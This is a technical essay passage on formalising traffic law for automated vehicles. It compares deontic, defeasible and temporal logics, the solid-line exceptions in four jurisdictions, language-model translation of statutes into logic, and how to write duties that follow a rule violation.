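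The reference judgements came from eight driving instructors and 24 ordinary drivers, all with Australian driving licences. Ten of them judged each manoeuvre. They watched a video of it twice, from three angles at once, and said whether it was legal. If they thought it was illegal, they also wrote down why.

On average, the participants agreed with the system about legality in 84% of clear cases and 59% of borderline ones. For why manoeuvres were illegal, the figures were 86% and 59%. They disagreed with the system in 122 of 400 judgements of legality, and 95 of those disagreements concerned borderline manoeuvres.

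These results support the encoding less than they appear to. In the 2023 study, Bhuiyan and colleagues say that agreement on borderline cases should ideally be close to 50%, because people cannot tell which side of the threshold a case falls on. A system that answered at random would also meet that standard, so only the clear cases test the rules. But the clear cases, with gaps of 1 m and 20 m, are too far from the 10 m threshold to show whether it is right, since a threshold of 5 m or 15 m would have produced the same verdicts.

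It is also unclear whether the people or the software were wrong when they disagreed, because neither the 2022 study nor the 2023 study reports a reference verdict from a judge or traffic lawyer. The 2022 study attributes the disagreements mainly to participants' mistakes. Some participants, including instructors, called a manoeuvre illegal because the car overtook on the left, which Queensland allows in several situations. The 2023 study is more cautious and says the reasons for participants' choices are unknown. The experiment shows that the encoding usually matches drivers' intuitions in easy cases, but not whether it matches the law.

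### Time limits and who must act

The Queensland rule base has no clock. Anything that depends on the past has to be packed into an atom, such as driver_HasPassed_anotherDriver, and a query has to work out whether it is true. Metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually", handles this directly. If another car cuts in and the automated car should restore a safe gap within 3 s, a designer can write:

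- always(cut-in → eventually, within 3 s, gap ≥ safe gap)

Several groups have encoded German traffic law in temporal logic. According to Manas and colleagues, Maierhofer and colleagues began with motorway rules on following distance and overtaking, and later used MTL for rights of way and traffic lights at intersections. These encodings also handle numbers easily. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, includes the German rule that a driver must be able to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. A common formula for the safe gap adds the distance covered during the reaction time to the car's own braking distance and subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. If both travel at 20 m/s, the reaction time is 0.5 s, and the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s² but the automated car at only 8 m/s², the safe gap is 10 + 25 − 20 = 15 m. In DDL,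 a single atom would stand for this whole calculation.

Exceptions are harder to write in MTL. The German rule requires drivers to "generally" keep this distance, so a designer has to put each exception inside the formula, as in "always((following and not in a convoy) → gap ≥ safe gap)". Each new exception means editing the formula again, whereas in DDL the designer adds one rule and one ranking. MTL also has no operator for permission. A driver in a convoy satisfies the formula because its condition is false, but the formula doesn't record that the law allows the short gap. The way planners combine such formulas adds to the problem. *SanDRA*, for example, joins the traffic rules to each candidate action's specification with "and", so an action that breaks any one rule fails the whole specification.

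Chan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, keep the defeasible rules and add time to them. They extend an earlier version of the logic that attaches a time interval with a start and an end to events. But a moving car often can't predict when an event will end. For example, it can detect that a van has stopped, but not when the van will leave. Chan and colleagues therefore allow right-open intervals, which have a start but no fixed end, so the car can reason about ongoing events. These intervals would also suit a duty to return to the lane, since nobody knows in advance when the car will have fulfilled it.

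Chan and colleagues also add the directed obligation, which names the person in charge of an event separately from the person who carries it out. If a child in the back seat undoes a seat belt, the child performs the act but an adult may be responsible for it. Chan and colleagues want automated cars to be able to detect misbehaviour by passengers, and they illustrate the logic with the UK Highway Code. The Queensland encoding shows why plain DDL is inadequate here. Rule 145 forbids a driver who is being overtaken from speeding up, which is encoded as [F] anotherDriver_IncreaseTheSpeed. The person bound by the rule appears only in the atom's name, which the reasoner cannot parse.

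In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke list four criteria for choosing a formal language: expressiveness, decidability (whether software can always reach an answer), scalability and adaptability. MTL is more expressive about time, while DDL is easier to adapt when a new exception appears. A designer can combine them by having a temporal-logic monitor decide whether "the car has been over the line for more than 3 s" is true, then using that statement as an atom in a DDL rule.

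### Objections about meaning, authority and coverage

One objection to the Queensland approach is that it moves the hard legal questions from the rules into the atoms. Rule 140 depends on whether the driver can overtake safely, and the encoding represents this condition with the atom driver_CanSafelyOvertake_vehicle. The proof is rigorous, but it doesn't help determine what "safely" means.

The queries can also contain errors that are not visible in the DDL rules. In the test that Bhuiyan and colleagues print, a vehicle is in the centre of the road if its lane number is less than the total number of lanes and at least the total divided by that lane number, rounded down. On a three-lane road, the test picks out lane 2. On a two-lane road, lane 1 fails the second condition and lane 2 fails the first, so no vehicle can count as being in the centre. A ban that depends on a vehicle making a U-turn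 from the centre would never apply there. Another test counts a road as multi-lane only if the car's own lane number is above 1, so a car in lane 1 of a four-lane road fails it.

The best reply is that these mistakes can at least be found. Each interpretation has a name and a query, and an engineer can correct the query without changing the traffic rules. A driving policy learned from examples has no separate interpretations to inspect. *Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers* (2024), the project's longest account, describes identifying rules and vague expressions that need more interpretation as a purpose of the framework. The reply works only if someone with legal knowledge reads the queries as well as the rules, and there are 694 of them.

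In a German project reported in the proceedings edited by Borges and colleagues, Westhofen and colleagues handled vagueness more carefully. They worked with a carmaker and a law firm, and wrote each rule in two versions. One version detects when a driver has certainly complied, and the other when a driver has certainly broken the rule. For the following-distance rule, the first version exempts convoys and the second also exempts cars at or below 10 m/s, because drivers pulling away in a queue may lawfully be closer together. A car that follows too closely at 5 m/s outside a convoy has therefore neither certainly complied nor certainly broken the rule, so the software leaves the case open and a person can decide it.

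A second objection is that there may be no correct encoding to aim for. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act into DDL. Working independently, they produced no identical rules, and only about 3% of their rules had the same meaning. After they agreed on a common set of terms, that share rose to between 26% and 53%. The Queensland project used fixed patterns for its atoms partly because a shared vocabulary helps, but much of the disagreement in the experiment remained. Only courts can give an authoritative reading, and they rule only on the provisions that come before them.

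Engineers and lawyers can interpret the same term differently without noticing. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of an engineer who trains a perception system on wheeled road vehicles, while the lawyer who interpreted the rule meant "vehicle" to include trains and trams. Both would approve the same formula, and the car would then follow a tram too closely. The researchers propose having lawyers define each term through simpler ones until they reach things that the sensors can detect, and keeping a record of every definition so that a test failure can be traced to the mismatch.

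The objection about coverage has the weakest reply, because the Queensland experiment tested only overtaking, in eight simulated scenarios. The simulator reported positions and speeds directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the method handles errors in perception. According to the 2023 study, the method does not run in real time. Maher's linear-time result applies only to the proof, not to the hundreds of queries that come before it, so it does not establish whether the whole method could run in real time. The researchers planned to extend the work to lane changes, roundabouts and intersections, and to test it in a real automated car.

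The German project identified more than 160 rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111 of them, using over 600 terms. The team tested 26 rules in simulation. Only 62% of the formalised rules were complete, because the others relied on terms that the team could not fully define. Most of the unfinished work is therefore defining terms, which would still be necessary in a different logic.

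### Language models as drafters

Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of legislation a day by hand. They asked several language models to write DDL from part of an Australian consumer code for telecommunications, and compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. A version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on other parts of the code produced 45 rules, of which 36 matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion. That is 80% of the model's rules and 69% of the experts'. The model's rules matched the experts' more closely than the three human coders' rules matched one another's, but the two comparisons used different texts, and the model had learned from examples in the experts' own style.

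Results for traffic law are similar. According to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), TR2MTL, which uses GPT-4, translated rules from the German code and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic with 72.91% accuracy. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to translate into Prolog, a logic programming language, 20 rules that German courts have derived from the solid white line. Their best prompt got 15 right. It led the model through four stages: who does what, what the road looks like, the logical form, and the final code. A prompt with 19 worked examples got 12 right, and the same kind of prompt got 11 when the rules were reworded in a controlled form of English. With only 20 rules, the difference of three between the top two prompts could easily be chance.

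The errors matter more than the averages because some of them affect permissions, which are needed to express exceptions. *PolicyKG* (2026) tested whether a small model, Mistral 7B, could sort 443 rules from institutional policies into obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The model classified 86.9% of the rules correctly, but it labelled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations, apparently because "may" is ambiguous. The same mistake in rule 140 would oblige a car to overtake whenever it had a clear view and could do so safely. Horner and colleagues saw this mistake with an early version of their prompt but not with later ones, and every deontic label was correct when they compared the models' output with the experts' rules.

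Inconsistent vocabulary was a more lasting problem with their models. The experts always used the atom resolvable15Days, but most of the models used variants such as resolveIn15Days and resolvedBy15Days for different clauses. A person reads these as the same condition, but a reasoner treats them as different, so a rule that requires one won't apply if the reasoner has established only another. When the researchers gave the models a list of earlier atoms to reuse, the models used them in the wrong places.

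Zin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 also handled time and vague terms poorly. It tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition, and it wrote conditions such as safe_distance without a number. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer translation mistakes. They would still have no number for "safe" if the statute doesn't give one.

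Neither study shows that a model can rank rules reliably. Zin and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 captured many "unless" clauses but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules took precedence. Horner and colleagues left the superiority relation out of their test because it seldom occurred in their text. A traffic code needs that relation. Without its third line, the encoding of rule 140 proves neither that the car may overtake nor that it may not, even when the road ahead is clear.

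## Writing the exceptions that allow a solid line to be crossed

A designer encoding an exception to the solid-line rule first has to find one in the local traffic code. Whether the car behind the delivery van may cross the line depends on the country and can also depend on the state.

### What four traffic codes allow

In Britain, Rule 129 of the Highway Code (*Lines and lane markings on the road*) lets a driver cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a pedal cycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less.

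Queensland's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009* requires drivers to keep to the left of the dividing line and lists the sections that contain exceptions. Section 139 permits drivers to cross the line to avoid an obstruction, and section 139A permits them to cross it to pass someone on a bicycle or a personal mobility device, such as an electric scooter. Both sections cover single and double solid lines.

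California's *Vehicle Code section 21460* forbids driving to the left of double solid yellow lines. It makes exceptions for left turns, U-turns and places where authorised signs have moved the lanes off centre, but not for passing an obstacle. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* includes an exception for drivers whose side of the road is closed or blocked, but only if construction or other signs direct them to the other side. That exception doesn't cover a lane blocked by a parked van with no such sign.

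By Prakken's account, passing the van would also be illegal in the Netherlands.

| Code | What a driver may cross to pass | Conditions | Who decides on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Stationary vehicle; cycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle at 10 mph or less | Necessary; road clear | Driver |
| Queensland | Obstruction | Clear view of approaching traffic; necessary and reasonable; safe | Driver |
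| Queensland | Bicycle or personal mobility device | Clear view; necessary to leave the legal gap; safe | Driver |
| California (double yellow) | Nothing, unless signs direct traffic across | Signs in place | Whoever has authority to put up the signs |
| Netherlands | Nothing, on Prakken's account | None given | An authorised official, whose directions override signs and rules |

A court may later disagree with the driver. Courts can also add to the rule, as German judges have done for the solid white line.

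The British and Queensland exceptions look alike but cover different things. Under Queensland's dictionary, an obstruction includes a traffic hazard, but a vehicle is not an obstruction merely because it has stopped in traffic or is moving slowly. NRMA's *When can you cross unbroken lines*, a guide from an Australian motoring club, lists a fallen tree, a crashed vehicle and a broken-down car as examples of obstructions. Neither text mentions a delivery van. A van that has stopped outside a queue probably counts as an obstruction, but a designer who encodes it as one is interpreting the law. The van's hazard lights are useful evidence, because Queensland allows drivers to use them when a stopped vehicle is obstructing others.

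Rule 129 allows drivers to cross the line to pass a "stationary vehicle", with no exception for the last car in a queue at a red light. If the software treats crossing as "necessary" whenever the vehicle ahead isn't moving, the automated car will drive past the whole queue as soon as the oncoming lane is empty. The opposite problem arises with a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph. A driver in Britain may cross the line to overtake it, but in Queensland its low speed alone does not make it an obstruction.

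When deciding whether it is reasonable to cross a solid line, a driver in Queensland must also take into account the hazard of driving on the other side. This requirement is hard to turn into an atom because the hazard is a factor to weigh, not a yes-or-no condition. The requirement reflects how road authorities use such lines. According to California's *Vehicle Code section 21459*, one purpose of the state's markings is to show where traffic volume or the curvature of the road makes driving on the left hazardous. A solid line is therefore some evidence that the driver can't see far enough.

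### How far away the oncoming car must be

Neither "clear" in Rule 129 nor "clear view" in section 139 comes with a distance. The 67 m worked out earlier for the van leaves no margin. A designer might require 2 s between the moment the automated car is back in its lane and the moment the oncoming car reaches it. The minimum distance at the start of the crossing is then:

- D = L + v × (L/u + m)

L is the distance the automated car travels over the line, u is its speed, v is the speed of the oncoming car and m is the time margin. For the van, L is 25 m and the pass takes 3 s. At 13.9 m/s, the oncoming car covers about 69 m during the 3 s pass and the 2 s margin, so D is about 25 m + 69 m = 94 m.

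The table gives D in metres for other speeds, with the same 25 m and the same 2 s margin.

| Automated car | Oncoming at 50 km/h | Oncoming at 65 km/h | Oncoming at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 20 km/h | 115 | 142 | 169 |
| Steady 30 km/h | 94 | 115 | 136 |
| Steady 40 km/h | 84 | 102 | 119 |
| From standstill at 2 m/s² | 122 | 151 | 181 |

A car that has stopped behind the van needs 28 m more than one that arrives at 30 km/h and keeps going. Software that uses 94 m in both cases will pull out too late whenever the car has waited first.

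The distance the sensors can see must also be at least D, just like the distance to any car they have detected, because there may be a car just beyond the last visible point. Suppose a bend limits the view to 100 m. If the automated car holds a steady 30 km/h, the pass is acceptable only if a hidden car is doing no more than 54 km/h, since (100 − 25)/5 is 15 m/s. If the automated car slows to 25 km/h, D rises to 103 m for an oncoming speed of 50 km/h, and the pass is no longer permitted. With a view of 80 m, the car has to wait because every D in the table is longer than that.

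Each exception needs its own distance, even though Rule 129 uses the word "clear" once for all of them. If the automated car must gain 15 m on a cyclist riding at 16 km/h while it is over the line, then at 30 km/h it needs 3.9 s and travels 32 m, and D is about 113 m. An atom roadClear, defined as "nothing within 94 m", would be correct for the van, but the distance would be too short for the cyclist.

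A designer could also use the margin to encode Queensland's extra requirement for solid lines, for example by setting it to 2 s at a broken line and 3 s at a solid one. The extra second would raise D for the van from 94 m to 108 m. The regulation does not specify this one-second difference.

### Four ways to write the exception

Once the conditions have definitions, the designer has to connect them to the ban. With the defeasible rules introduced earlier, and with the scores that many planners use, there are four common ways to do it:

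- Inside the ban: if there is a solid line, and it is not the case that (stationaryAhead and necessary and roadClear), then [F] cross.
- As a permission with priority: r1 is solidLine ⇒ [F] cross, r2 is stationaryAhead, necessary, roadClear ⇒ [P] cross, and r2 ≫ r1.
- As a defeater: r1 stays the same, and stationaryAhead, necessary, roadClear ⇝ [P] cross.
- As a reward: the car loses 10 points for each second over the line and gains 10 points for each second in which the three conditions hold.

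Since a defeater cannot establish a permission, the car will pass the van only if other code treats anything not forbidden as allowed. That approach may suit a crossing that the law does not address, but Rule 129 uses the word "may", so a permission is closer to the text.

The other methods differ when the designer adds a second exception, such as the one for slow cyclists. If exceptions are written inside the ban, the designer must edit the original rule, as with a temporal-logic formula. A permission or a defeater can be added without editing the ban. Unlike a permission, a defeater doesn't need a new ranking, provided that nothing ranks the ban above it.

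Queensland's amendments show how much rewriting the first method can require. The state added the cyclist exception in 2014, and in 2024 it added section 134A, for vehicles at least 7.5 m long on bends and left turns. Both times it also had to amend section 132, because the ban there lists the sections that limit it. The 2014 amendments also changed the rules on dividing strips, painted islands and marked lanes, which have their own bans. Software that keeps exceptions inside its bans needs the same set of edits. If the programmer misses one, the car could be allowed to cross the centre line to give a cyclist room, but not the line between two lanes going the same way.

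A separate permission is easier to add, but it can allow too much. Section 132 does not name section 134A among the exceptions for double solid lines. Read alone, though, section 134A applies to any dividing line, which the dictionary defines to include two parallel lines. If a designer encodes section 134A as a permission that outranks the ban, a long lorry could cross double solid lines on a tight bend. Following the list in section 132 fits the text better and would not allow this.

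Prakken suggests a way to get some of the benefits of both methods. Designers first write the rules and rankings much as the law has them, and software then translates them into rules with explicit exception clauses. His example is the Dutch duty to keep to the rightmost lane, which has an exception for motorway traffic jams. Instructions from an authorised official override both the duty and the exception, so they appear twice in the translated version, once as an exception to each rule. Nobody has to maintain that repetition by hand, and an engineer justifying a driving policy can see everything that limits the rule behind it.

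Rewards are easy to add but can accumulate. Suppose a cyclist is riding slowly past the parked van, so that both exceptions apply at once. Each second, the car loses 10 points for being over the line but gains 10 for the van and another 10 for the cyclist, so it earns a net 10 points for every second it spends in the oncoming lane. A designer who anticipates this problem can prevent it by capping the total reward at the size of the penalty.

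### When the car cannot tell whether the road is clear

Suppose a parked lorry hides part of the oncoming lane, so the software cannot prove roadClear. If the exception is written as a permission or a defeater, the ban on crossing the line still applies, as it did in the encoding of Queensland's rule 140. The ban also applies if the exception is written inside it and the software treats an unproved atom as false.

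This safe result depends on the exception requiring positive evidence that the road is clear. If the designer had written "no oncoming car detected" instead of roadClear, a blocked camera would satisfy the condition in all of these encodings. Leaving roadClear out of the permission and adding a defeater for a blocked view is also risky. The defeater would stop the reasoner from concluding that crossing is permitted, but it would not restore the ban, because the permission's conditions would still hold and the permission would still outrank the ban. The reasoner would then return no verdict when the view is blocked.

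A planner that uses rewards typically works with probabilities. If it assigns a 90% probability to the road being clear, the expected penalty is 1 point per second, or 3 points for the whole pass. If each second of waiting loses 1 point, the car will cross whenever the expected wait is more than 3 s. Even if the road is certain not to be clear, the penalty is only 30 points, so the car will cross when the expected wait is more than 30 s unless a separate penalty for collisions prevents it. The planner is trading a legal condition against waiting time, which the designers of a lane-marking rule probably did not intend.

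### The Dutch clause on danger and impediment

Some exceptions apply to traffic rules in general. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids behaviour that does or may cause danger on the road or impede traffic. According to Prakken, the article covers dangerous conduct that no specific rule mentions, and it also acts as an unwritten exception to specific rules when doing what they require or permit would cause danger or impede traffic. It takes precedence over the detailed traffic regulations because it is part of an act of parliament, which outranks them.

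The part about danger is fairly easy to place in a rule base. A rule such as "danger ⇒ [F] cross" would rank above every permission to cross, including any that the legislature adds later, so the car could never use a written exception to justify a dangerous pass.

The part about impeding traffic is harder to apply to the van. Prakken describes passing a stationary vehicle where the line is solid as illegal but socially acceptable. Yet a car that waits behind the van holds up everyone behind it, so Article 5 might seem to release the car from the duty to stay in its lane. One could reconcile the two by saying that the van is impeding traffic and the waiting car is merely stuck behind it. Prakken does not discuss this, and a designer could not settle it from the wording of Article 5.

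He doubts that rule-based software can apply such a clause directly. A program can apply an exception only if somebody has written it in specific terms, and "danger" and "impediment" cover too many situations to list. Dutch case law on liability is too varied to define them. He proposes instead that designers adopt a policy that complies with a vague term without defining it fully, preferably under standards that government and industry develop together. The 94 m rule could be such a policy. It need not define exactly when a road is "clear", as long as a court would accept that a road that passes the test is clear.

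### How the double-yellow rule disappeared from SafeAuto

Automatic translation can lose an exception that the source text states plainly. *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn California's handbook into rules for checking the actions that a driving model proposes. One prompt rewrites each passage as an instruction with conditions and an optional "unless" clause, and a second prompt turns that instruction into logic. Both prompts use the double-yellow rule as their worked example, so readers can follow it through both steps.

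After the first step, the rule still has all its exceptions: the carpool lane with an entrance on the left, the signs that send traffic to the other side, and left turns and U-turns across a single set of lines. The second step groups these exceptions by action. The atoms for the carpool lane and construction go with changing lanes and passing, while those for driveways and private roads go with turning left. The pair of yellow lines is named LeftSingleSetDoubleYellow in the first group and AdjacentSingleSetDoubleYellow in the second, so a reasoner treats them as unrelated atoms. The handbook also prohibits driving over two sets of double lines that form a barrier, but the logical version has atoms only for turning across them.

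The second prompt tells GPT-4o to ignore conditional permissions, which it identifies by the word "may", and to output nothing for a passage that contains only permissions. This does little harm to the handbook's double-yellow passage, where the exceptions follow "unless". But the British and Queensland rules give the exception for passing the van in a sentence with "may", so the translation would keep the ban and drop the exception unless the first step had already reworded that sentence as an "unless" clause.

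The final rules for DriveLM, one of the two driving datasets in the study, are even simpler. The car must not steer left if there is a single or double solid white line on the left, and there are no exceptions. No rule covers yellow lines, although the software has an atom for a single solid yellow line and the prompts contain a detailed rule for double yellow lines.

SafeAuto has some flexibility because each rule carries a weight learned from data and the software picks the most probable action overall. If the driving model suggests steering left and the rule favouring its suggestion has enough weight, that rule can override the one about the line. The car might then cross lawfully to get around the van, but, as with the cancelled penalty, the weights would not represent what makes the crossing lawful. None of the atoms represents a stationary vehicle ahead or an oncoming car, so with the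 same lights, signs and lines, the rules would give the same answer even if a lorry were approaching.

Zhang and colleagues report that the checking step reduced the rate of rule violations on DriveLM from 1.03% to 0.75%, a difference of about two cases out of 685. If they used their own list of rules to identify violations, a lawful pass around an obstacle would have counted as one.

### Whether vehicles should use tolerated crossings

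In Britain and Queensland, a car that can apply the written exception rarely needs to break the rule to pass a van. The dispute is about places where the rule has no written exception and people cross the line anyway. The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo's cars go around a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line, which would be a violation in California under the wording of section 21460. The company's practice does not show that the police have agreed to overlook the violation.

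Prakken argues for such crossings because he sees the law as only one consideration in driving. He adds that traffic law itself aims at efficient as well as safe traffic. A car that waits behind a van for 20 minutes when the lane beside it is empty serves neither aim very well.

He also describes a Google car that Californian police stopped for doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a long queue behind it. The case shows that a cautious car can get into legal trouble, but it offers only limited support for crossing the line, because California's rule against impeding traffic exempts drivers who slow down to comply with the law, as a car waiting at a double yellow line does.

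Liability is a stronger argument against tolerated crossings. According to Prakken, liability for Dutch traffic offences depends largely on whether the driver broke a rule and, in some cases, whether harm followed. Courts seldom accept claims of exceptional circumstances. Dutch law does allow someone to break a rule when this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest, and Prakken gives the example of driving a wounded person to hospital. Delivering a parcel on time or relieving a passenger's boredom is unlikely to qualify. People may therefore tolerate the crossing until it ends in a collision, and then the violation counts against whoever is responsible for the car.

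Programming every car in a fleet to cross a solid line also differs from one driver crossing it once, because the company decides in advance and its decision applies at bends and hills its engineers have never seen. People tolerate drivers crossing the line under conditions that nobody has written down, so the company has to invent its own conditions and regulators have nothing to test them against.

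Changing the law is the better remedy where there is time. Queensland did this for drivers who needed to cross the line to give cyclists enough room, setting conditions that anyone can read and encode. Until the law changes, there is a reasonable case for letting a car pass a van that is plainly blocking the lane, under stricter distance limits than a written exception would require, but the designer should not record that choice as a permission.

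Bhuiyan and colleagues describe an early system by Morignot and Nashashibi that relaxes traffic restrictions, such as the ban on crossing solid lines, when safety requires it. According to Prakken, the system's rules could refer to a manoeuvre being illegal but could not determine whether it was. A designer who wants to allow tolerated crossings needs software that can do both. The rule base should still conclude [F] cross, and the planner should separately decide to cross anyway. The log will then show a violation, and the vehicle will still have a duty to return, which [P] cross would have removed.

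## Writing duties that begin when a rule is broken

A rule base that still derives [F] cross after a car has crossed the line can include a duty to return, but the designer has to write it. The rule "If the car is over the line, it must go back" is not enough, because a car that followed it literally halfway through a lawful pass would turn into the side of the van it was passing. A usable reparational norm has five parts: the violation that triggers it, the party that owes the duty, a deadline, the event that discharges the duty, and a statement of whether the primary norm still applies in the meantime.

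### What goes wrong when a part is missing

The trigger for the duty to return has to include the words "without permission", so that a lawful pass doesn't create the duty. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a standard puzzle with the same structure. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. However, a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The seaside exception has to suspend the colour rule as well as the ban, because a lawful fence can be any colour.

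In practice, a car responds when it detects an apparent violation. Its software also needs an explicit way to represent that a violation has occurred, which some formal systems still lack. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), which adds obligations to a logic of actions and their effects, leaves violation predicates and the duties they trigger to future work.

Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act, which Lawniczak and Benzmüller analyse, makes the provider of a high-risk AI system responsible for correcting it when it does not conform to the Act. A designer must likewise decide who is responsible for each duty that begins when a car leaves its lane. The car can steer back, but the company that runs it is better placed to report the crossing to an authority. If a single norm says "return and report", the planner has no manoeuvre that counts as reporting, and the company may assume that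 the car has already reported the crossing. Writing two norms with separate atoms, such as car_return and operator_report, avoids this confusion.

If the duty to return has no deadline, a car that has been over the line for 30 s has not yet broken that duty, because it may still return. Any further duty that depends on a failure to return can't begin either. Article 20 of the Act requires action "immediately", and another provision requires an authority to investigate "without delay". A designer has to replace such words with a number of seconds, which can't be zero because the car needs time to move.

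When a duty ends depends on whether it requires achieving something once or maintaining it for a period. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) criticises a formalisation that treats a compensating duty as one of maintenance, although the legal text suggests achievement. If a designer made that mistake with "be in your own lane", the duty would never end, and the car would break it when passing the next parked van, even with permission to pass. The opposite mistake is worse after a collision. If "be at the scene" only has to be achieved once, a car that has just hit someone fulfils the duty immediately and may drive away.

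A discharge condition can also be true too early. *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) proves that a norm becomes empty if its reparation is always true, because every possible situation then satisfies the norm. Suppose the duty to return ends when the car's midpoint is in its own lane. A car that has drifted 0.3 m over the line still has its midpoint in its own lane, so the duty would end at the moment of violation, without the car moving back.

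The last part of writing such a duty is deciding whether the primary norm still applies after a violation. If it lapses at the first violation, the car has no reason to avoid a second one. Hatschka and colleagues tested rules of this kind on an agent playing Pac-Man. Under their "vegan" rules, the agent must never eat a ghost. Under their "weak vegan" rules, the ban on eating the orange ghost ends once the agent has eaten any ghost, and the agent must stop for one move after each ghost it eats. The agent ate about 18 orange ghosts per 1,000 games under the vegan rules and 43 under the weak vegan rules. The lapsed ban may not explain the whole difference, because the weak vegan rules also gave the blue ghost the highest priority, and the agent ate fewer blue ghosts under them (2 instead of 13).

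The primary norm should stay in force after a violation, but separate from the new duty. Suppose people should keep their promises and should apologise when they don't. In a carelessly designed logic, it follows that someone who has broken a promise ought to keep it and apologise for not keeping it. Logicians call this pragmatic oddity. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, avoid it by letting two obligations combine only if neither depends on a violation of the other. For the car, the combined obligation would be "do not cross the line, and report that you crossed it", which it could never satisfy.

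### A permission that lapses halfway past the van

Suppose the automated car is passing the van at 30 km/h and has covered 15 m of the 25 m when another car turns into the street 40 m ahead and approaches at 50 km/h. The automated car needs 1.2 s to cover the remaining 10 m, so with the 2 s margin used earlier it needs a clear stretch of 10 + 13.9 × (1.2 + 2) = 54 m. Because the other car is only 40 m away, the road no longer counts as clear and the permission lapses.

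If the automated car carries on, it is back in its own lane after 1.2 s. In that time the oncoming car covers 17 m, and the gap between the two cars shrinks from 40 m to 13 m. If the automated car stayed in the oncoming lane, they would meet about 0.6 s later.

If it brakes hard instead, at 8 m/s², it stops after 1.0 s and another 4.3 m. By then it could almost have finished the pass, but it is standing in the oncoming lane, 19.3 m into the crossing. Reversing that distance at 2 m/s takes nearly 10 s more, not counting the time to change gear and get moving. At a steady speed, the oncoming car would travel about 149 m during the whole manoeuvre, so its driver would have to stop.

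To retreat without making the other driver slow down, the automated car needs a gap of about 134 m, compared with 27 m to finish. Any single oncoming car that is far enough away for a retreat is therefore also far enough away for the car to finish. Retreating is useful only when something blocks the way forward, for example if the van's driver has walked into the space where the car was going to pull in. The norm can reflect this with two rules:

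- d1: overLine, noPermission, finishClear ⇒ [O] finish
- d2: overLine, noPermission, finishBlocked, retreatClear ⇒ [O] retreat

The atom finishClear requires free space in the car's own lane beyond the van and a gap of at least R + v × (R/u + 0.5), where R is the distance still to cover, u is the car's speed and v is the speed of the oncoming car. Here that is 34 m, so d1 applies and the car must finish. The margin is 0.5 s instead of 2 s because the car is already in the oncoming lane and only has to decide how to leave it. The atom finishBlocked requires positive evidence of an obstacle, and retreatClear requires free space behind the car and enough time before the oncoming car arrives. If neither rule applies, the planner has to choose between bad options by ranking the rules they break.

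| Part | Entry for the lapsed pass |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any part of the car over the line without permission |
| Who owes the duty | The automated car |
| Deadline | 1.7 s to finish, or 12 s to retreat |
| Discharge | The whole car on its own side |
| Primary norm | Still in force, and the log shows a violation until discharge |

This treats the words "provided the road is clear" in Rule 129 as a condition for the whole pass. They could also be a condition only for starting it, in which case the car keeps its permission and commits no violation. The car should still finish the pass, so a designer who prefers that reading would keep both rules, have them take effect when the road stops being clear, and log no violation.

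### Three encodings

Let a be "the car stays on its own side unless it has permission to cross", b "the car returns by the deadline", and c "the car stops at the next safe place and waits for a remote operator to check it". The encodings differ in whether the car is still in violation after doing b and whether it may choose b instead of a.

The simplest encoding is the conditional obligation O(b|¬a), which requires b when a is not done. It settles neither point because it doesn't state that a was obligatory, so the designer has to add O(a) as a separate norm. The car then remains in violation of O(a) after returning, and the two norms don't make b an alternative to a.

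Standard deontic logic, the best-known system, can't represent this pair of duties properly. It counts something as obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, and in an ideal world the car never crossed the line and has nothing to return from. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) points out that a situation remains less than ideal even after the agent fulfils the later duty. A logic for such duties therefore needs at least three levels, with never crossing ranked highest, crossing and returning next, and crossing without returning lowest.

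The compensation operator, ⊗, expresses those levels. In the chain a ⊗ b ⊗ c, a is obligatory, b becomes obligatory if the car violates a, and c becomes obligatory if it also violates b. The chain needs ⊗ rather than an ordinary "or" because ⊗ puts a first, whereas "a or b" treats both equally. Governatori and Rotolo call a situation ideal if a holds, sub-ideal if the agent violated a but fulfilled a later duty in the chain, and non-ideal if it violated all of them.

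They also give a rule for building chains, which lets software derive a ⊗ b from O(a) and O(b|¬a) and discard the two separate norms. This changes how a drive is graded. A car that crossed and returned is in a sub-ideal situation under the chain, but under the separate norms it is in a non-ideal one, just like a car that stayed out, because it broke O(a) and that norm includes no reparation.

When one violation triggers several duties, the designer should write a separate chain for each duty. If breaking rule a means that the car must return and the operator must also report, the chains are a ⊗ return and a ⊗ report. Under the single chain a ⊗ return ⊗ report, the order would require the operator to report only if the car failed to return.

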